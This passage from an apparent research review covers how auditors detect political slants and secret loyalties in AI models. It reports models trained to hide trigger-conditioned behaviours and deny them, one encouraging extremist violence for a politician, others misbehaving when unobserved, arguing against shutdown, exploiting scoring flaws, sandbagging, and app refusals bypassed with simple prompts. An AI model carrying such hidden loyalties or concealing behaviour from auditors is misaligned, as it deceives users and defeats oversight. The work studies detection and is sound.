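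The test compares the model's outputs, so it should work for fine-tuning too, but Kröger and Barkett tried it only on prompts and warn that other ways of changing the model might be harder to isolate. The test detects any change in the answers, political or not, and even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. If an owner changes only the prompt, a positive result is informative. If the owner ships the slant as part of a new model, the tone, length and vocabulary of the answers will probably change as well, and the test will flag an update with no slant just as readily.

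Control questions with no political content would help an auditor detect a slant. Graham and colleagues included some, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the answers barely changed after the economics training. An auditor who found a large change on taxes and almost none on jigsaw puzzles would have stronger evidence of a political slant than one who had asked only about taxes. The auditor could then read the answers, or have a judge model score them, to see which way they had shifted.

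The auditor needs a baseline of answers saved before the owner introduced the slant. If the owner slants a model before its first release, the public can't collect those answers, although answers from the previous model could serve as a rough substitute. Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. At a 5% threshold, an auditor who tested an unchanged model every day for a month would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the daily results were independent. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but requires more answers to detect the same shift.

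### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks our owner's assistant, in varied wordings, whether a $15 minimum wage would cost too many jobs. Before an update, half the answers agree. The auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching a rise of that size. With p₁ for the share that agrees before and p₂ for the share after, the number of answers needed each time is roughly

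n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 answers before the update and the same number after it.

That is easy with a developer interface and feasible, if tedious, by hand. Halving the shift to be detected roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take nearly 1,600 answers both before and after. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, and that many answers before and after would reliably reveal only a rise of about 24 percentage points or more.

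These figures hold only if the answers are independent. An auditor who repeated one question 390 times could measure the shift on that question very well, but would learn little about the rest of the topic. If the model gave almost the same reply every time, most of the repetitions would be wasted. A better test uses many different questions, repeats each a few times, and asks the same set before and after the update.

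### Spillover into other topics

Fine-tuning on one subject often changes answers on others. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race and found that it then leaned strongly right on science. Emergent misalignment is a more alarming version. In the original experiment, which Graham and colleagues summarise, models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly on tasks unrelated to code.

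Graham and colleagues found that training data that looks harmless can still shift a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Their right-leaning economics examples contained no slurs or conspiracy theories and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Training on them shifted the model's answers about politics and about everyday matters such as holidays and food. It also made the model more likely to choose right over left when asked about physical directions. When the team asked the model open questions about its views on various social groups, 28% of its answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's. An explanation they favour is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would.

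Spillover into other topics should make a trained slant easier to notice than our owner's prompt line, which affects only answers about minimum wages. Open questions would probably reveal the slant better than a survey. On a standard set of opinion-poll questions, the partisan score in Graham's study started at +0.05 and moved only to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

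An owner can reduce the spillover, though, and may do so without trying. When Graham and colleagues mixed their right-leaning examples with an equal number of ordinary assistant conversations, the shift remained significant in only 2 of 10 unrelated categories. The left-leaning version kept about half its effect and remained significant in all 10. Rewriting the answers in a typical chatbot style also weakened the spillover, as did using a smaller model from Google. Commercial developers already mix many kinds of data and train for a consistent assistant style, so their slants may spread less than the ones in these experiments. An owner can also train a model to show its slant only under a trigger condition, which makes the slant harder to detect by questioning.

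Spillover also makes a slant harder to attribute. A model that leans a little to one side on everything looks much like the many models that lean unintentionally. An auditor may notice the shift on a different topic from the one the owner trained on, and the owner may not have intended any political effect. In another experiment, Graham fine-tuned a model on 62 right-leaning answers to business and finance questions, on topics such as portfolio allocation, revenue forecasting and pricing. This produced about three-quarters of the ideological shift of the full economics set. An auditor who found that model leaning right on criminal justice would have little reason to suspect the pricing advice, and even an honest owner might not be able to explain the lean.

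## Can outsiders tell whether a slant lies in the weights or in the prompt?

An auditor who finds a slant by questioning a model still has to work out where the slant comes from. One way, attribution by removal, is to remove part of the product, ask the same questions again, and see whether the slant remains. The auditor can remove the system prompt, the search tool or, if the model is downloadable, the provider's servers.

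Suppose our owner's assistant dwells on job losses whenever people ask about the $15 minimum wage. An auditor asks the model the same questions through the developer interface, without the owner's system prompt. If the answers become balanced, the slant depended on the prompt. If they stay the same, it didn't, and the auditor can try switching off web search next to see whether the search results cause it.

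Neither result is conclusive. A slant may disappear with the prompt even if it also depended on how the owner trained the model to respond to that prompt. It may also remain because of other text that the auditor couldn't remove.

### How much change counts

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the auditor has to compare the effect of a removal with that ordinary variation.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test that did this with ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. In the final days before the November 2026 US midterms, 160 users in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic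 side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

The two answers without memory show how much ChatGPT varies by itself. Answers with and without memory differed by more than that, but only by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward the user's party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, as it would in our owner's assistant.

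These results are preliminary, and they don't suggest that OpenAI wanted to flatter anyone's politics. But they show that people can trace even a faint slant to one component by removing it, if enough of them repeat the test. A single user who switched memory off and asked again could not notice a shift of a tenth of a point.

### The New York Times tests of Grok

Because xAI had published successive versions of Grok's system prompt, outsiders could test the model with old versions as well as with no prompt. In 2025 the New York Times used the developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results.

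One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Musk then publicly objected to a Grok reply that called right-wing violence deadlier, and he promised a fix. Under the July 6 prompt, which called for politically incorrect answers, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a similar case. Musk disliked Grok's choice of misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization and said he would fix it by morning. Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

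By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved answers to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Just after the antisemitic posts of early July, an update shifted the answers sharply to the left, but xAI reversed it within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

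The number of answers that moved each way would alone be weak evidence of a push to the right. With 41 questions, "more than half" could mean as few as 21, and a third is about 14. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The split by subject is more persuasive, because random variation would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other. A single left–right score for the whole test would have hidden much of this change, because the movements partly cancel.

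The Times took the leftward answers as a sign that Musk's control was limited. That seems right about control through prompts. xAI's prompts told Grok to distrust the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but they did not tell it to be conservative. A model can follow those instructions without taking the conservative side on abortion.

The best evidence about the cause comes from a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions and that the Times called "Unprompted Grok". Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public version's slant. This is a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two versions, since the prompt is the known difference between them.

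The method has two limitations. If the Times ran all the old prompts on one model, as seems likely, the test isolates the effect of the prompts but cannot show what xAI changed in the weights over the same months. The test could also use only the prompts that xAI had published, and xAI blamed the worst behaviour of July on instructions missing from those prompts. Removing the prompt does not produce a model with no slant either, since "similar to ChatGPT" compares the model with a chatbot that gave mostly left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test.

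### Which candidate, and why?

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the coming midterms. It used the developer interfaces and tested the models both with web search and without it. It gave the models only the name of each race and told them to pick one candidate without hedging.

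The main sample covered 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo asked each model about each race three times, which makes 1,437 answers per model. News reports said that GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok the Republican 92% of the time. Those percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates, as 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, showed by recalculating them from Convovo's public data. The full counts look like this:

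| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused to choose | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66% of its answers. Both leans are large, and they persisted in districts where voters strongly favor the other party. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 strongly Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 strongly Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

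The models also searched differently. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. So the sources might have caused the choices, or an existing lean might have led the models to those sources.

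Parikh reran 30 races with search off at the request of the news site TechCrunch. GPT, now given the candidates' names, chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three races. Parikh took this to mean that GPT's decision is already "in the weights", whereas for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that matters.

The case that GPT's preference lies in its weights is fairly convincing, though the preference wasn't necessarily deliberate. It persisted without web search, so it didn't depend on what the model found online. Text that OpenAI adds to requests could in principle be responsible, but the parts users recovered from GPT-5 covered things like the date and the length of answers.

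Grok's results are seriously limited because it mostly stopped answering, and the test can't measure whether a preference remains when Grok refuses. Three Democrats in a row would have been very unlikely if Grok had kept its 92% preference for Republicans, but these were the few races in which it didn't refuse, and they may have been unusual. In the main test, for instance, Grok tended to favour the Democrat when the Republican was caught up in a scandal.

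A larger follow-up has the same problem. With search off and the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. As 林 points out, this version both removed web access and added the list of candidates. The list might well make a model more cautious by itself. Convovo also tried the original wording without search, which changes only one thing. But a model given only the name of a race then has to know from its training who is standing, and many candidates for Congress are obscure.

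Even a clean result would not show that Grok's slant began in its searches. The model writes its own search terms, so something must lead it to look up crime instead of healthcare. That could be its weights, the ranking in xAI's search tool, or an instruction. Parikh suspected that both models were searching for reasons to support leans they already had. If so, removing search took away Grok's way of justifying a choice, and the lean might come from somewhere else.

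An instruction in the prompt is a real possibility. Every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could neither read nor remove. That is roughly 900 words, about a hundred times the length of our nine-word line about job losses. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They could also be harmless, since a model with a search tool normally receives a description of how to use it. Switching search off and recounting the tokens would help test this. If most of them disappeared, the tool description would be the obvious explanation, although that description could include a political instruction.

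OpenAI objected that the study had tested a developer interface with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation". ChatGPT and Grok's consumer app both declined to recommend anyone when Convovo asked them the same question. The objection is a fair point about what most people see, but Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) calls it incomplete because Parikh later got round the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations much like those in the study. That suggests that the apps' safeguards hide the preference without removing it. The study did not test whether the preference also affects ordinary conversations, such as a question about which issues matter most this year.

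### Why did Grok 4 look up Musk's opinions?

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts on X before answering political questions, and that its answers tended to agree with them. According to AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*, the developer Jeremy Howard and others reproduced this in new chats, where no earlier conversation could have prompted it. Because the searches were visible, people argued about what caused the behaviour, not whether it was real.

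The prompt that users obtained from Grok 4 contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. For controversial questions, its instruction was to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", which is close to the opposite. AI News therefore lists fine-tuning as a possible cause alongside hidden instructions. For example, xAI might have rewarded answers that matched Musk's views, and the model might have learned to look those views up.

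Willison thought neither was necessary. In his view, which Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* summarizes, the searches came from a chain of inferences. A model trained on the internet has learned that xAI makes Grok and that Musk runs xAI. When a user asks for its opinion, it may infer that its maker's opinion is relevant and search for it, in which case nobody at xAI intended the slant.

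xAI then changed the prompt. The new text said that responses must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. AI News describes the behaviour as gone after the update. But the success of the fix does little to identify the cause. A firm instruction to ignore Musk could override an earlier instruction, a trained habit or an inference. It is easy to assume that a problem solved in the prompt must have started there, and this case shows why that doesn't follow.

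An auditor could have narrowed the possibilities by giving Grok 4 a search tool and a blank system prompt through the developer interface. If Grok 4 had stopped searching for Musk, the auditor would have suspected xAI's prompt. If it had continued, the auditor would still have had to determine whether the searches came from a trained habit or from an inference the model made. Removing parts of the product can't separate the two, because both depend on the weights.

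It might help for the auditor to state in the system prompt that a different company had built the model. A model that was inferring whose opinion mattered might then start looking up that company's chief executive, while one with a trained habit of consulting Musk should keep consulting him. The result could still be unclear, because Grok also learned its own name in training and might disregard the prompt. Outsiders would have needed xAI's training records to settle whether the company intended the behavior.

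### Running the weights without the provider

When a company releases a model's weights, an auditor can run the model on their own computer, without a hidden system prompt, a filter on the company's servers or live search. This is particularly useful for testing Chinese chatbots. If one of them won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the refusal could come from training, an instruction or a filter that screens replies. If the downloaded model also refuses, instructions or filters on the company's servers can't fully explain the refusal.

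As a precaution, an auditor can read the chat template, a short file released with the weights that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none. The auditor can read and delete this default prompt, unlike a prompt hidden on a server.

Bladon and Bent compared base and assistant models from seven developers, looking at state-aligned answers rather than refusals. They ran downloaded weights on a single consumer graphics card. Unlike the tests of Grok, their comparison also removes the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

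They measured the slant as follows:

1. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. Each type of dispute had versions in which either the first or the second country was the aggressor.
2. For each account they asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second.
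3. They read the probabilities that the model gave to answers A and B, and computed log P(A) − log P(B). A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. They repeated this with the countries in reverse order and averaged the two scores, in case the model simply preferred whichever came first.
4. They kept the 31 accounts for which the preference reversed between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. In the others, the models may have been reacting to the wording.

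The table gives the scores for favouring China in English, for the four Chinese developers.

| Model | Developer | Base version | Assistant version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.37 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's preference for China can't come from Alibaba's servers, because they weren't involved. The base model didn't show the preference, even though it had learned mainly from Chinese-language text. This again points to the later training as the source. Qwen favoured China far more strongly over Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than over Indonesia (+0.78), so Bladon and Bent describe the preference as more anti-Western than pro-Chinese.

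The evidence for a general rule is weaker. All three Western assistants moved away from China and three of the four Chinese ones moved toward it, but with only seven developers, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The pattern is statistically significant when the size of each change is taken into account (p = 0.032), but much of the average comes from Qwen. GLM had the second-largest change among the Chinese models, but that result is also doubtful because its "base" version behaved unlike the other six and may already have received some assistant-style training.

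A base model could also have a preference that this test doesn't reveal, as Bladon and Bent say, though the same questions did reveal one in Qwen's assistant version. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger Chinese models now in use.

A slant in the downloaded model is good evidence of a slant in the weights the company released. If the downloaded model is balanced, that is only weak evidence about the company's own app, because the app may run different weights or add a prompt or a filter.

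### Can the weights and the prompt both be responsible?

Other research suggests that a slant may lie in the prompt rather than the weights. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) assigned models ideological characters in the system prompt, varied what users revealed about their own identity and opinions, and scored the political stance of the answers. The assigned character explained much of a model's stance, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could then shift that stance.

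Studies of this kind report the share of variance that each factor explains, usually written η². It is the variation in scores that goes with one factor, divided by the total variation:

η² = SS(factor) / SS(total),

where SS is the sum of squared differences from the average. Such a share is easy to mistake for a measure of how powerful prompts are in general. It depends on which prompts the researchers chose and on what else they allowed to vary.

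Suppose training has shifted one version of our owner's assistant a point to the left and another a point to the right, leaving a gap of 2 points. An auditor tests both with a prompt that moves the answers 3 points to the left and another that moves them 3 points to the right. If the effects add up, the variance due to the weights is 1 and the variance due to the prompts is 9, so prompts explain 90% of the total. If the auditor instead uses milder prompts that move the answers 0.3 points each way, the variance due to the prompts falls to 0.09 and they explain about 8%, although the gap between the two versions is still 2 points.

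The finding that prompts explain most of the variation in a model's political answers is compatible with the finding that Qwen's slant came from training, because each approach measures the effect of what it varies. Bladon and Bent changed the weights and kept the prompts nearly constant. They added one neutral sentence for the assistants to reduce refusals, and checked that it didn't produce the result. The research on assigned characters changed the prompt and kept each model's weights constant. An owner can slant a model through its weights or its prompt, and a prompt strong enough to turn a model into a partisan can hide a moderate slant in the weights.

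Qwen's training produced a preference for China, and the language of the question determined how strongly it appeared. With the same weights, Qwen favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 in English, about 7 to 1 in Chinese, and between 2 and 3 to 1 in French. An auditor who tested it only in French would have found a mild lean and might have thought it unimportant.

Removing the prompt to measure its effect works best when the effects of prompt and weights add up in this simple way, because whatever disappears can then be attributed to the prompt. The effects may not add up if, for example, an owner trains the assistant to dwell on job losses only when its system prompt contains a certain bland phrase about house style. Removing the prompt would then remove the slant, so the prompt would seem to be the cause even though it contains nothing political. The auditor could test for this by giving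 the same prompt to another company's model. If that model shows no slant, the prompt alone can't be producing it, and the auditor has a reason to look at the weights.

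## Can a slant limited to certain topics or users escape questioning?

Fine-tuned slants tend to spill over into other topics, which gives an auditor more chances to notice them. An owner can prevent much of this spillover by training the model to slant its answers only under a trigger condition and answer normally otherwise. Suppose our owner's assistant dwells on job losses when asked about the $15 minimum wage, but only if the user has mentioned living in a swing state. An auditor who asked about the wage 390 times without mentioning a state would get only balanced answers.

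### Hiding the condition in the weights

A system prompt can impose the same condition, but only in words, such as "if the user lives in Michigan or Pennsylvania, stress the job losses". Anyone who extracts that line learns what the slant is and who receives it. The owner could have the serving software add the instruction only for selected users, but both the instruction and the software's rule for choosing those users would still be readable. With fine-tuning, the finished product contains no such text. The model learns the link between swing-state users and job losses from examples, and that link is spread across billions of weights.

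*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, illustrates the difference between putting a behaviour in a prompt and training it into a model. For half of the models, the training examples came from another model, whose long prompt described the behaviour and ordered the model to deny having it. The finished models ran with a one-sentence prompt that gave only an invented name and developer. Extracting the long prompt would have revealed the behaviour and the order to deny it, but the short one contained neither.

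A hidden slant that serves a particular person, party or state is a secret loyalty. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar drew attention to the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) limits the term to cases where somebody intentionally caused the model to advance the interests of that person, party or state, and users, operators and auditors were not told. This excludes unintended slants, so Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions may not have been a secret loyalty.

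Secret loyalties vary in how often they activate and how much they leave to the model's discretion. In the simplest case, a password makes the model produce a fixed sentence. In the broadest, the model looks in every conversation for ways to help its principal. Our owner's slant is between the two, since it activates under a specific condition but has no fixed wording.

### Questioning a secretly loyal model

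Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested whether questioning could expose such a model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to be loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

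Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who were not extremists, and in at most 1% of those with extremists who supported a different politician. In ordinary chats, the models predicted the next word almost exactly as the original Qwen models did, so an auditor would have learned very little from general questions.

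Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty:

- They asked the model directly whom it served, when and how.
- They wrote the beginning of the model's reply, ending with words such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue.
- They did the same in what looked like the model's private notes.
- They removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty.
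- They let the model write the user's messages as well as its own, so that it questioned itself.

Lamerton and Roger ran ten prompts three times each for each of the five techniques, which gave 150 replies per model. They repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge. They did not count a vague confession as a detection, because models under pressure often invent hidden agendas. The table gives the share of all replies that exposed the loyalty, and the best result for any one technique.

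| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Best single technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, plus the trigger condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, plus the politician but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33% |

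Knowing the condition alone did not help, perhaps because these techniques mostly ask the model about its loyalty instead of staging a conversation that would activate it. Knowing the politician helped a little, as direct questions then exposed the 7-billion-parameter model in 5 of 30 replies (the 17% in the table). In three other versions of that model, trained on different mixtures of data, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 replies at this level.

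These rates are per reply, so they are less discouraging than they look. If one reply in ten exposes the loyalty, an auditor who asks 30 times has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one, assuming the replies are independent. But the auditor would have to distinguish a real confession from any invented ones. Lamerton and Roger could do that because they knew the actual loyalty. They also used an AI judge that had a full description of the loyalty, and about a third of the replies it flagged were false alarms.

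They also used Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, in which one AI model holds long conversations with another. They ran 20 conversations per model for each amount of information they gave Petri. Its scores barely distinguished the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it was given both the politician's identity and the condition. When Petri had both, the three loyal models encouraged extreme acts for the politician in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, from the smallest to the largest. These rates don't prove loyalty, because the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model did much the same in 70% of its conversations, and a small model with weak safeguards may go along with any extremist.

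An auditor can deal with this problem by changing only the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, using their five techniques, 18% of replies appeared to reveal loyalty to the correct politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. With 50 replies for each politician, that is nine replies against two to four, which is suggestive but not decisive. Petri's scores also distinguished the correct politician from the others on three of its four scales.

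A hackathon entry from July 2026, described in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, gives weaker evidence for the same approach. The entrant questioned a 7-billion-parameter model directly and got only denials. When the entrant then gave it identical business and legal scenarios with different company names, the model recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The result comes from a single model, and the account doesn't give the number of trials.

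These results are limited evidence about political slants, partly because the samples were small. Zero detections in 150 replies is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 2%, and zero in 30 with a rate of up to about 11%. The loyalty was also unusually narrow. Even when Petri had all the information, it activated the loyalty less reliably than the prepared test conversations did.

The extreme behaviour also makes it hard to generalize. Few auditors would pose as a violent supporter of one politician, but any who did and saw the model encourage violence would recognize the problem at once. Our owner's slant would be much easier to trigger than Lamerton and Roger's, since an auditor only has to mention Michigan, but harder to recognize, since one answer about job losses would look normal.

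### AI agents as auditors

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. They then asked four teams of human auditors to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Lamerton and Roger put the success rate of direct questioning at 0% under realistic conditions, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls its results mixed. In a later auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

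People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so Sheshadri and colleagues used one to compare auditing tools on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and four versions share each behaviour. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the user discusses specific legislation. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In a third, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

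The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the suspect model and write system prompts for it, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any were right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
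| Continuing text without the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques similar to the ones that failed for Lamerton and Roger. They helped only when a second AI model generated a varied batch of 20 or 100 prompts. When the agent had to write its own inputs one at a time, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often used them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did.

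Some tools made the agent perform worse. Honesty steering led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. Petri's summaries also distracted the agent, which often followed their leads instead of exploring for itself. But the summaries helped with some behaviours. The agent found the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them.

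The way the team trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool. Half the models learned their behaviour from invented documents that described it, and the other half from sample conversations that demonstrated it. The team then trained every model not to confess. It gave some models only examples of good denials and gave others examples of confessions to avoid as well, which was more effective. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and been given only denials, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been given both kinds of example. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

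This is a problem for outside auditors because the owner chooses how to train the model. An owner would probably use sample conversations anyway, since they are a normal part of training an assistant. Tools that work well on one kind of test model may therefore give an auditor false confidence about a real one.

Two of the behaviours resemble conditional political slants quite closely. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version. Two of the prompt-generating tools raised that to 15 of 16, and some tools that read the model's activations also helped a lot. This may slightly overstate how well the tools work, because the team developed them on this same model.

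The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers was not in the development set, and the agent rarely found it with ordinary chat. Tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. The tool that worked had the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the model treated them with how it treated people from other AI companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. For both versions, the training against confessing contained only denials.

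The same method might reveal the slant in our owner's assistant. If the model keeps generating users from Michigan and Pennsylvania, the auditor knows which users to imitate. But most developer interfaces offer only ordinary chat, so an auditor would usually need downloadable weights to try this.

*AI Integrity* (2026) says that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. The AuditBench results suggest that this is too pessimistic as a general rule, since the agent did best with black-box tools. However, the results do not give a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had something to find, and an agent that must make ten guesses will make them even about a model with nothing to find.

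### Lightly training the suspect

All these methods depend on finding a conversation that reveals the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by training the suspect model a little and measuring how quickly it learns. They reason that a model which already has a behaviour under one condition should need less training to show it everywhere than a model which has to learn it from scratch.

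The procedure works as follows:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger condition. Kane and colleagues mostly used 450.
2. The auditor briefly trains the suspect on these examples, but lets the training change only a randomly chosen fraction p of the parameters it could change.
3. A judge model scores how strongly the suspect now shows the behaviour in answers to new questions. Call this score e(p).
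4. The auditor repeats the training with all the trainable parameters free to change, and computes R = e(p) / e(1). A value near 1 means that the limited training worked almost as well as the full training.
5. The auditor does the same with a model believed to be clean, or trains the suspect on behaviours that nobody suspects it of.

A high R for the suspect model and a low R for the controls suggest that the suspect had the behaviour before the audit. The choice of p matters because no model learns the behaviour with too few parameters, and all of them do with too many.

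Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten questioning techniques, with 100 replies each, could not distinguish these models from five clean ones. But after limited training that could change only 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model showed its behaviour more strongly than its clean counterpart did.

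A harder test had no clean models for comparison, only the suspect model's responses to five sets of examples. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the other behaviours. The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, Qwen3-14B. The examples used in this test were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, they were answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The seven models had the same combination of training that made the Llama versions hardest for Sheshadri's agent. But the agent had to discover the behaviour by itself, while Kane and colleagues already knew roughly what to look for and had chosen models that displayed their behaviour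 clearly.

The most realistic test involved a fault that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers, using a large automated search, had found prompts that made a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

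To check our owner's assistant, an auditor would write a few hundred answers that dwell on job losses, train the assistant and a similar model on them, and see whether the assistant picked up the habit faster. The auditor would not have to guess that the slant depends on living in a swing state, but the method would not reveal that condition either. Many models lean one way on the minimum wage without anyone having planned it, and such a model might learn the habit quickly too. An unplanned lean is very unlikely to appear only for swing-state voters, so the condition is the best evidence of intent.

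Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also requires training the suspect model. An outsider could do this with downloadable weights, and possibly through a commercial fine-tuning service if the provider adapted it.

### How expensive is the search?

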